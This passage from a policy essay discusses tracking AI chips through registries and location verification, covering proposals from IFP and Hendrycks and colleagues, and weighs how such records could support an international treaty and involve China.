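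Of the measures in the democratic lead strategy, chip tracking could help inspectors most. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department use chipmakers' sales records to keep a registry of AI chips, which it says would also support verification. IFP also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chips to confirm their locations. Hendrycks and colleagues would have officials verify the disposal of old chips so that nobody can quietly resell them. A treaty signed ten years from now would be much easier to verify if these records already existed.

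But enforcing an embargo takes different information from verifying a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a chip could locate itself to within tens or hundreds of kilometers. That is enough to show that it has crossed a border, but not which building it is in or what it is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore use such tracking only to supplement other evidence.

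An American registry would also leave out chips made by Chinese companies. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its AI chips like nuclear material, China may do the same, since neither wants terrorists to have them. They cite the American program that helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. That program offered Russia help, whereas current tracking proposals are largely meant to keep chips from China. China might be more willing to keep a matching registry if the United States offered something in return, such as permission to buy some of the chips China agreed to track.
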